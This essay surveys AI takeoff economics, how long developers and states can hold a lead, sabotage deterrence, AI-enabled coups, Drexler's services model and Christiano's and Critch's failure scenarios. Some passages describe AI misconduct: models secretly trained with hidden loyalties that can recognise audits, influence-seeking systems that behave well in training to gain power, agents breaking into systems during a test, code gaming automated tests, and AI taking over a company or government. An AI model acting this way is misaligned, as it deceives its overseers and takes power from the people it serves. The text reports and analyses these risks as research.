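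AI capability and the economy could take off years apart, both for this reason and because firms, regulators and builders take time to act. Bostrom defines takeoff by what machines can do, and Christiano by how fast world output doubles. The two are linked because higher output pays for more chips and data. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that this feedback can occur inside a single company, whose growing revenue buys more computing power long before national statistics show any change.

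### How growth could become explosive

An economy can use part of its output to build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine has fewer people to work with it and adds less than the one before. If AI and robots could do all the work, this limit would disappear. Twice as many machines would produce twice as much, and some of the extra output would go into building still more machines.

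Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a paper that first appeared in 2017, worked out what would happen next. Once machines do everything, the growth rate of output is

*g + sA − δ*

where *A* is the output per unit of machinery, *g* is the rate at which *A* improves, *s* is the share of output that goes into new machines and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose *s* is 20%, δ is 5%, and machines worth $2.50 produce $1 of output a year, so that *A* is 0.4. The stock of machines then grows by only 3% a year. If technology also improves by 5% a year, output grows by 8%. After 14 years *A* has doubled and growth is 16%, and after 28 years it is 32%. In this model, full automation doesn't make growth explode at once. It makes growth depend on how productive machines are, which keeps rising.

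Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which growth rises without limit but is finite at any date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a fixed date. That can happen if machines also take over the search for new ideas and earlier discoveries make later ones easier. But much of the evidence suggests that ideas are getting harder to find, and Aghion and colleagues note that a better researcher can't change how many discoveries are left to make.

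Davidson's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* asked whether world output might grow by 30% a year or more this century, roughly ten times its recent rate. Part of his case was that for most of history, more food supported more people, who had more ideas and produced more food, so growth slowly accelerated. This feedback loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI workers could restore it, because a richer economy could build more of them. Davidson concluded that economic theory gives no good reason to rule out explosive growth.

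In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth. They thought most of the obstacles were unlikely to prevent it, but they were not confident it would happen because of regulation, physical bottlenecks and the pace of automation. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) lets users test their own assumptions. In the model, investment raises effective compute, which increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and the extra output pays for more investment. The results depend heavily on how much compute it takes to automate everything, an unknown that also made Cotra's forecast uncertain.

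### Nordhaus's tests

If explosive growth were coming, there might be early signs of it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looked for six such signs, mostly in US data. He defined a singularity as growth of more than 20% a year.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Machines can easily replace labour (an elasticity of substitution above 1) | Unclear |
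| Productivity growth is speeding up | No |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Yes, slowly |
| The stock of capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Computers, software and similar assets make up a rising share of capital | Yes, slowly |
| Official statistics are missing rapid productivity growth outside the technology sector | No |

Even the two positive results from William Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity put it far away. In a simulation of his model, growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income reached about 80%. That share was around 40% and rising by about half a percentage point a year. At that pace, it would reach 80% in roughly 2100.

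The tests show that no explosion had begun, but they are weak evidence about when one might begin. The data predate ChatGPT, and extending a slow trend in a straight line assumes that it won't accelerate, which is the point in dispute.

### Weak links

Charles Jones devised the equation behind most models of an intelligence explosion, but expects AI's economic effects to arrive slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) sets out his historical argument. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. A desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth hasn't sped up.

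Jones attributes this to weak links in production, essential steps that limit the whole process, just as the tasks left to people limit partly automated AI research. If AI can't speed up a tenth of the work, the same workers can make at most ten times as much, however fast the rest becomes.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a more general formula. If tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy's costs become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

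*(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))*

where σ again measures how easily one task can replace another.

| Share of the economy that becomes free | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (all software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (half of all labour) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

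The 33% row is Jones and Tonetti's rough estimate for all cognitive work. They use a σ of 0.3, at which unlimited free cognitive work raises output by only 19%. The tenfold gain for a 90% share appears only when σ is 0.5. So the argument depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured in an economy where most tasks cost almost nothing.

The formula also leaves out displaced workers who move into the remaining tasks. If all tasks had needed equal amounts of labour, and everyone could do the last tenth of tasks equally well, ten times as many people would be doing them. At a σ of 0.3, output would still be limited, but to about a 27-fold rise instead of a 2.7-fold one.

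The main reply to Jones is that the remaining share doesn't have to stay fixed. At a σ of 0.3, each halving of that share raises output by about 35%, which adds about 3 percentage points to annual growth if the halving takes ten years and 35 if it takes one. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), output in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues can explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough.

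Jones (2026) accepts much of this, writing in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. The need to automate those links first delays the large gains, and the disagreement is mostly about how long that will take.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth per person reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be on the old trend. If every kind of machine improves as fast as computer industry machines have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060. If people have to do about 3% of tasks forever, growth in either scenario eventually falls to around 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work.

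In one version of the fast simulation, incomes explode even though capital's share of income stays at about 37%. This undermines one of Nordhaus's tests, because a flat capital share would not show that an explosion was far off.

The simulations use weak data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their lower estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The fast case also has incomes growing by 4.2% a year starting in 2020, which has not happened.

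Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of necessary tasks and underestimates how general AI will be. The author expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, which would require automation to move much faster than in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case. The table shows why the last few percent of tasks matter so much. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking the results will be the final weak link, even if AI does 99% of everything else.

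### Robots and physical production

Models of a software intelligence explosion leave out the step of turning ideas into physical goods. A company can copy a program in minutes, but making a robot requires motors, metals and a factory that someone must first build.

Aghion and colleagues consider an AI whose intelligence grows without limit. They think it uncontroversial that physical tasks are essential to production, so its direct effect on output might be modest. Its indirect effect could be much larger if it invents better ways to do physical work. But physics sets some limits that no invention can remove. Computing speed has risen about 100-billion-fold since the Second World War, while power plants have made only modest gains in efficiency because thermodynamics caps how much heat they can turn into work.

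For output to grow by 30% a year, the world's stock of machines, buildings and power plants would have to double about every two and a half years, or become much more productive. In the earlier example, where the stock grew by 3% a year, doubling took 23 years. Explosive growth therefore depends heavily on how quickly robots and factories could build more robots and factories, and benchmarks for language models give almost no information about that.

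Physical work seems more likely to delay explosive growth than to prevent it permanently. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) treats physical tasks as the bottleneck. In its model, high but finite automation costs can keep people in work as long as computing power is limited. If computing power grows without limit, human labour is sure to survive only if machines can never do at least one essential physical task, and such a task is hard to name with much confidence.

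### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the speed of AI's economic effects to depend on adoption. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet and argues that its effects will take decades. In a debate with Lifland that May, which dkalish describes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kapoor argued that industries will have to reorganise themselves around AI before they get its full benefits, and that people will keep important jobs monitoring and checking it.

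Electricity is the standard example. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that factories were slow to rebuild around the electric dynamo. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came when owners redesigned the whole building so that each machine could have its own motor.

Lifland conceded that Kapoor's forecast was plausible but thought it less likely than continued rapid progress. He expected the human role in checking AI to be brief, because AI would soon do that better too. He and his co-authors also expect competition between the United States and China to remove many obstacles. In *AI 2027*, for instance, both countries set up special economic zones with fewer rules.

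AI also differs from electricity in that it might help with its own adoption. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that capable AI could do the technical work of fitting itself into a company's systems and plan staff training. His median estimate for adoption is ten years, because personal computers took about 20 years to spread and AI has so far spread faster. He gives a 25% chance that adoption takes less than three years, and considers regulation the main reason it could take longer than ten.

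Alexander expects AI's abilities to grow faster than its use. He gives a 25% chance that AI will surpass the greatest human experts in 90% of fields within a year of being able to do most knowledge work, a 50% chance within four years and a 75% chance within ten. He therefore thinks superhuman AI will probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading. These probabilities are his own judgements, but it is consistent to accept much of Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption and still expect superhuman AI soon.

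### What the economy looked like in 2026

Companies are using AI more, but its effect on their profits is harder to find. The share of firms answering yes to a US Census question about AI use rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

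Mert Demirer and two colleagues found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). The weak-links argument predicts this pattern, since AI made writing code much easier but people still had to decide what to build, test it and find users.

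The clearest sign of an effect on employment is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers, but they see no general loss of jobs.

Both sides expect weak overall effects at this stage, so we can't use them to judge which view is right. If AI makes firms that produce 22% of output 5% more productive, total output rises by 1.1%. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.4 percentage points a year, which is hard to detect among the economy's normal fluctuations. In Jones and Tonetti's slower case, a future in which machines eventually do everything and one in which people always remain essential look the same for about 75 years.

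The speed of adoption should be more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor will look right if AI agents become reliable at week-long projects and most large companies still report no effect on profit several years later. If each new generation of AI spreads through firms much faster than the last, the comparison with electricity will look much weaker.

### Could power shift before output does?

Kokotajlo's objection to using GDP to measure takeoff would still apply if adoption were slow. An AI that was extremely good at hacking, persuasion or weapons research might gain a great deal of power, or give it to its owner, even if most firms never used it.

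Jones's model gives some support to this worry, although he is sceptical about rapid growth. If production depends on ten essential links, improving nine achieves little, but breaking one can stop everything. Jones warns that weak links may therefore slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks, for example if someone used AI to attack the financial system.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a capable AI is not necessarily a powerful one, because how much harm it can do depends on what people let it control. Institutions can keep it away from important systems until it has proved reliable. This is a good argument about hospitals and power grids, whose operators decide what to install, but it is less reassuring about AI that breaks into systems nobody gave it access to, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

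Alexander gives a 25% chance that within three years of AI being able to do most knowledge work, humans will no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 50% chance that this happens within ten years. He thinks superhuman persuasion could bring this about earliest, and that it might not require wide adoption of AI. In the scenario he considers most likely, though, humans lose the ability to stop such an AI around the time GDP rises sharply, in the late 2030s and early 2040s. In that scenario, AI can do most knowledge work in 2031, and more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s.

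## Would one developer or state gain a decisive lead?

If AI can change the balance of power before it changes economic output, a developer's lead could matter long before growth statistics change. Bostrom reasons that a developer whose head start is longer than the takeoff would gain a decisive lead. If developers' takeoffs overlap, the outcome depends on how much progress the leader can make during its head start.

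Suppose the leader is four months ahead when AI starts to accelerate its research. The table shows two extreme cases, one where only the leader speeds up and one where everyone does.

| New pace of research | Lead after four months if only the leader speeds up | Time a rival needs to cover the original gap if everyone speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 4 months of ordinary progress | 4 months |
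| 3 times as fast | 12 months of ordinary progress | 40 days |
| 10 times as fast | 40 months of ordinary progress | 12 days |

A four-month head start could become overwhelming or almost worthless. In an intermediate case, a rival would follow the leader's path exactly, four months late. If progress sped up to ten times its ordinary pace, the rival would still be four months behind, but the gap in ability would grow to 40 months of ordinary progress. That is nearly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out 42 months later.

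### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Christiano expected a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people concluded that nobody could dominate then, because rivals would stay close behind the leader and unite against it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's view of takeoff but still estimated at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to do so.

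He began with military history, arguing that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If history runs 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years, and if it runs 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough.

A project could get that far ahead without discovering more than everyone else combined, because it can use every public discovery plus its own secret ones, while its rivals can't use its secrets. Kokotajlo thought leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research, since they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Kokotajlo also expected investors or governments to support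 the leader for several years, so it would not have to reveal its best work by selling it.

The military comparison is weakest for the period since 1945, because a country with 30-year-old nuclear missiles can still destroy the cities of a much more advanced enemy. A decisive lead today would require a way to disable such weapons or deter their use.

Kokotajlo himself later found a different mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose every project gains one idea a month, and the leader has 36 more than its nearest rival, a three-year lead. If public research then speeds up tenfold, the rival gains ten ideas a month and reaches the leader's old total in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need to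 be 360 ideas ahead.

He compares the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. Public research acts like a strong wind behind both cars. If the wind supplies 90% of the acceleration, the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong because leads shrink automatically as general progress speeds up, unless the leader produces a large share of that progress. He still thought a company would probably have a decisive lead if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

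The correction makes the argument more useful because it shows what to measure. AI that everyone can buy speeds up both the leader and its rivals, but a company that keeps its best model for its own researchers speeds up only itself. The size of that speedup depends on the strength of the research feedback loop.

### How long do leads last now?

Leads between individual models have been short since early 2024. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the top place changed hands 17 times between then and June 2026. The median time at the top during that period was about seven weeks, and no model stayed there for 100 days.

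These figures exaggerate the turnover between companies, because Epoch AI counts models rather than developers. One OpenAI model, o1, replaced another, o1-mini, at the top, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row from September 2024. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is not statistically significant.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also follow the leaders fairly closely. Epoch AI found that they lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in the years before. It compared each day's best open model with the latest closed model that was not significantly better. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

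The gap between the United States and China is somewhat larger. According to Epoch AI, every model to lead the ECI since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at about six and a half months.

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
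| Open-weight behind closed models in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese behind US models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Chinese behind US models, late 2026 | About 6.5 months |

The cybersecurity figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which also reports on GLM-5.3, a lagging open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A rival six months behind may therefore still be able to do serious damage, which makes it harder for the leader to dominate.

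Other reports describe a much smaller gap. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index as finding that the difference between US and Chinese performance had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October.

A small percentage gap in scores can mean a lag of several months. GPT-4's ECI score is only 25% below GPT-6 Astra's, although 42 months separate them. On that scale, a 3% gap in early 2026 would have been nearly four months' progress. The percentage can also be very different on another index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports scores on Artificial Analysis's index of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, a gap of 28%. Lags in months are easier to interpret because they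 compare each model with a level that others reached on a known date.

### What public rankings hide

Rankings include only models that outsiders can test. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly, and it adds about two months to the US lead for this reason. The figure is a personal estimate, but rankings probably do understate the US lead. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for the public tests.

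A company can also give selected partners early access to a strong model. Anthropic let partners use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that a few months of privileged access can be valuable, though it doesn't prove that Mythos caused the whole increase. These partners used the model for defence, but an attacker with the same head start could have kept the flaws secret.

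Developers whose models get similar scores can also have very unequal resources. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. If one company could run 16 times as many copies of its model as another, it would be more powerful even if the two models were equally good.

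### What closes a lead, and what widens it

IFP calculates that, on past trends, this advantage in computing should put the United States about 13 months ahead. That is plausible, because if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example based on recent trends, a developer with equally good algorithms but a sixteenth of the computing power would be just over 12 months behind.

The observed gap is about half that. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. It estimates that distillation narrows Chinese developers' gap by about six and a half months, though it has little direct evidence to calibrate the figure. ChinaTalk estimates that the total benefit of following the leader is somewhat larger. A developer that waits a few months can buy the same specialised training data for perhaps a tenth of the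 price, read about techniques that others have tested, or steal a rival's model.

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to resist this copying by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect users who are harvesting outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the harvested data by 90–99%. But a model working as a coding agent still has to deliver code, and many of its actions take place on the customer's computer. Rivals can copy both the code and the actions, then use software tests to discard the failures. Middlemen in China also resell access to Claude. Tom's Hardware reports that China's lag could grow to nine months if distillation becomes harder and the United States tightens its rules on renting chips.

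Staff who change employer take ideas with them, which tends to close gaps between neighbouring laboratories. This helps China less than people often assume. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites research showing that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as US ones and have fewer chips for experiments.

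Imitation can keep a follower close to the leader but can't put it ahead, because the follower runs out of things to copy as it catches up. Imitation also depends on the leader releasing its models. If a company kept its strongest model secret and used it for research, its rivals would have less to copy just as the company was speeding up. But a secret model earns no revenue, and a rival that sells its models can spend the income on more chips.

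At present, a country looks more likely than a company to gain a decisive lead. The best American models overtake each other within weeks, while the best Chinese ones are months behind. Kokotajlo's review reports that Christiano thought a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a smaller entity such as a corporation could. A government could turn a national lead into a single project's lead by merging its leading laboratories.

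### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might come to dominate without attacking anyone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Davidson, Forethought, 2025) considers whether the first country to automate its economy could grow until all others were small by comparison. When all countries grow at the same steady rate, their shares of world output stay the same. But if growth accelerates as an economy automates, the country that starts first always grows faster than those behind it, so its share rises.

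Suppose a country produces a quarter of world output and its automated economy takes off a year before anyone else's. If its output doubles every three months, it grows 16-fold in that year. Its share of world output rises from 25% to 84%, even if nobody else becomes poorer. If the others then follow the same path, they catch up only when the leader's growth slows.

The result depends heavily on that rate of growth. At 30% a year, with the rest of the world growing by 3%, the leader would need almost five years to reach half of world output and about 14 years to reach 90%. That would give other countries time to copy the leader's machines, buy them or build their own. Limits on physical production therefore make the argument much weaker.

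The leader would also depend on other countries for much of that time. Advanced chips require equipment, materials and factories in several countries, and suppliers could refuse to sell. But they might choose to keep selling, because trade with a booming economy would make them richer in absolute terms even as their share of the world economy shrank. A huge economy could pay for a very large military effort, but it would not by itself remove other countries' nuclear weapons. Outgrowth could make an existing lead permanent if physical growth is fast enough, but nobody yet knows whether it will be.

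### Seizing power from within

Kokotajlo objected that Christiano's comparison between companies and countries missed a scenario in which a corporation takes over the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some illegal acts, rather than by fighting it. He thought the corporation's own AI systems would probably have taken over the company first. On this view, the leader needs an advantage over the institutions around it, which may be much weaker than the rest of the world combined.

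*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes a version in which people remain in charge. Anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers to obey, officials to keep working and many others not to resist. Their refusal to cooperate is one of the main protections against a coup. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might be able to seize power without that cooperation.

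The report describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly have military AI systems built to obey him personally instead of the law. An executive or engineer could secretly train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve its users. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. A small group could keep exclusive access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons, and use it before others knew what it could do.

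Chan and colleagues raise the same concern, arguing that existing checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. Someone with secret access to a frontier system could use it to persuade key decision-makers, and automating state functions could later reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

AI armies loyal to one person seem a more distant danger than a small group having exclusive access to advanced AI. Governments would first have to trust AI with weapons and command, and they could refuse or insist on systems from several developers. Exclusive access already happens routinely, since a few employees use each new model before anyone outside the company does. But so far rivals have usually matched the leading public model within months, which limits what such a group could do. Faster private research would give the group more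 time with abilities that nobody else could counter.

The proposed safeguards against these routes are for developers to let outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, record how staff use internal models, and share strong capabilities with several parts of government. Finding a hidden loyalty would be difficult if the model could recognise a test, so the audits might give false confidence. Sharing access is easier to verify, but it gives more people access to dangerous capabilities.

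### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Rivals might sabotage a project before it gained a decisive lead. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of sabotage would deter any state from trying to dominate the others. Rivals could start with cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, attack data centres. The three called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

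In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi describes what states would fear. If AI could do most or all work, a country's economic power would depend mainly on how much AI it could run. AI might also produce weapons that gave one side military dominance, such as advanced drone swarms or cyberweapons. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that rivals might attack first for fear that a modest lead could become decisive.

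Stable deterrence requires more than a plausible motive. An important advance in algorithms can happen on ordinary-looking computers, which makes it harder to detect than a missile launch. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that MAIM therefore has an observability problem, because a state could miss a real breakthrough or mistake routine progress for one. MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state would have to attack while its rival was still only doing research, and judge for itself when that research had gone too far.

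Sabotage might also fail to do lasting damage. A destroyed data centre takes time to replace, but a developer can keep copies of its model and code elsewhere. The attacker would have to repeat the attack or reach an agreement while the project was recovering, and each attack would risk a war.

Another difficulty is that an attack would erase a smaller share of a larger lead. Suppose an attack stops the leader for four months while a rival continues at the old pace. The rival would catch up if it had been four months behind, but if the leader was ahead by 40 months of ordinary progress, it would lose only a tenth of its lead. States would therefore have the strongest reason to strike early, when they had the least evidence that a decisive advantage was coming, and the leader would have the strongest reason to hide its progress until an attack could no longer stop it.

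## What could happen in a world with many powerful AI systems?

If no developer or state gains a decisive lead, several will have powerful AI at the same time, and each could run millions of copies. Writers since 2014 have described such a world very differently. Some expect an economy of cheap digital workers, others automated services that stay under human direction, and others a gradual loss of human control that no AI planned. They disagree mainly about what form AI will take and whether competition will help or harm people.

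### Workers that anyone can copy

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that human wages could fall below what people need to live on if companies can copy digital minds that do every job as well as a person. A company would keep adding copies until another one would earn less than it costs to run. Competition would then push the price of the work down to that cost, which is mostly hardware and electricity, and a person doing the same job couldn't charge more. Bostrom compared workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors had taken over their work.

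People could still live well on income other than wages. Nearly all output would go to the owners of land, machines and shares, so even a small investor might become rich in a fast-growing economy. Someone with no savings would depend on charity or the state.

Digital labour could get cheaper very quickly. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a digital worker that costs $20 an hour today would cost about 31 cents in three years. They also expect suppliers of such work to become interchangeable, which would make it hard for any of them to charge much more than their costs.

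Bostrom's argument applies fully only when AI can replace people in every essential task. Until then, automation can make the remaining human work more valuable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a path on which wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

Robin Hanson described an economy of this kind in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumed that the first machines to match people would be emulations, or "ems", scans of particular human brains running on computers. Employers would make huge numbers of copies of a few exceptionally productive people. A typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a human, and the economy would double every month or so. Ems would earn little more than the cost of running them, while humans lived on their investments. The era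 might last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as a thousand years or more.

Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the leading systems of 2026 are general models trained on text, code and images. Hanson's predictions about how ems would live and work depend on human psychology, so they mostly don't apply to these models, but his reasoning about copying does. He expected ems to make short-lived copies of themselves for single tasks, and companies now start many copies of a model for an afternoon's work. But companies don't have to pay a model a wage, so whatever customers pay above the running cost goes to the companies that own the model and the chips.

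### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford, thought it was misleading to picture a superintelligence as a single agent with goals of its own, as Bostrom usually did. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a model called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which superhuman ability comes as a large collection of services, each with a limited task such as translation, programming or engineering design.

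One of these services is developing new services. AI research consists of tasks that people do, and AI can automate them one at a time, so each advance could help produce the next without any system rewriting its own code. The collection would be generally intelligent even if none of its parts had broad goals.

Drexler's case for safety depends on keeping development separate from use. A translation system could contain more knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry than any person has and still only translate. If developers optimised it for quality and efficiency, they would remove any computation that didn't help with translation, so it would be unlikely to form long-term plans. They could also test a fixed product before releasing it. Drexler concluded that general, self-improving agents would offer little extra value. He expected advanced services to exist first, and thought people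 could use them to control any dangerous agents that came later. But he warned that services could empower bad actors or help someone build such agents.

Drexler was mostly wrong to expect broad abilities to come from combining narrower systems. Developers found it easier to train one general model and direct it to particular tasks. The same model can translate a letter, fix a program and draft a contract, which spreads the cost of training over many uses.

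Drexler was much more accurate about how people would use AI. Companies run a general model as many agents, each with its own instructions, tools and task. Developers train a model separately from most of its use, and a released model doesn't normally rewrite itself. AI also speeds up AI research in roughly the way he described, by taking over parts of a company's ordinary research process.

The safety argument is the part most weakened by the change in components. A narrow translator lacks the skill to break into a computer, but a general model has that skill even while translating, and only its training and permissions keep it from using it. Longer tasks weaken these limits, because an agent working on a week-long project needs memory and access to other systems. Many customers also want agents for open-ended jobs, such as running a business for profit, which a set of separate services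 would do poorly.

In his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler called the framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". Today it is more useful as a prescription than as a description. Developers can still give agents short tasks, few permissions and no memory of earlier work, but they now have to impose these limits on systems that could do much more.

### Getting what we can measure

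Christiano's March 2019 essay *What failure looks like* also assumes that many organisations use AI widely, but he expected this to go badly. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. Suppose a police force wants to halve the number of reported crimes. It could prevent crime, which might take years, or make crimes harder to report. A system that tries thousands of strategies and keeps whatever lowers the number will probably find ways to make reporting harder.

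Christiano expected that people would at first notice such failures and choose better measures. As society became more complex, though, they would need AI to make the corrections and would again have to judge the results by something easy to measure. Companies might report record profits and governments might report record levels of satisfaction while people lost any real influence over where society was heading. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

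Christiano's other concern was AI that seeks influence. An influence-seeking system has a good reason to perform well in training, because developers give more power to systems that do. This makes it hard to distinguish during training from a system that does what people want, and testing for good behaviour may select for systems that are good at passing tests. Such systems could cooperate for years, until a war or cyberattack made so many of them fail at once that people couldn't recover. Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers, though he found it very plausible that it would by default.

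The AI of 2026 is close to what this essay assumed. Developers improve general models by trial and error, and these have improved fastest at work a computer can check. The code that passed METR's automatic tests but failed manual review is a small example of getting what we measure. The public evidence for AI that patiently seeks influence is much weaker, although a system that did this well would be hard to detect.

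Christiano later explained why people might be unable to change course. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, he imagined society delegating its work to 100 billion AI employees. People would have nobody else to do the work, and the AI workforce could stop them from reversing the change.

### Production webs

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described in 2021 how people could lose control even if no AI was trying to take it. His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Companies that let it make more of the decisions outcompete those that don't. Largely automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing start trading with one another and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

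People enjoy cheap goods at first, so they have little basis to complain to a court or regulator. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

Critch tells three versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another. In the third, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with looser rules grow faster and the others relax theirs. All three end the same way because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates the next step. Shutting down one company would achieve little, since another would take its place.

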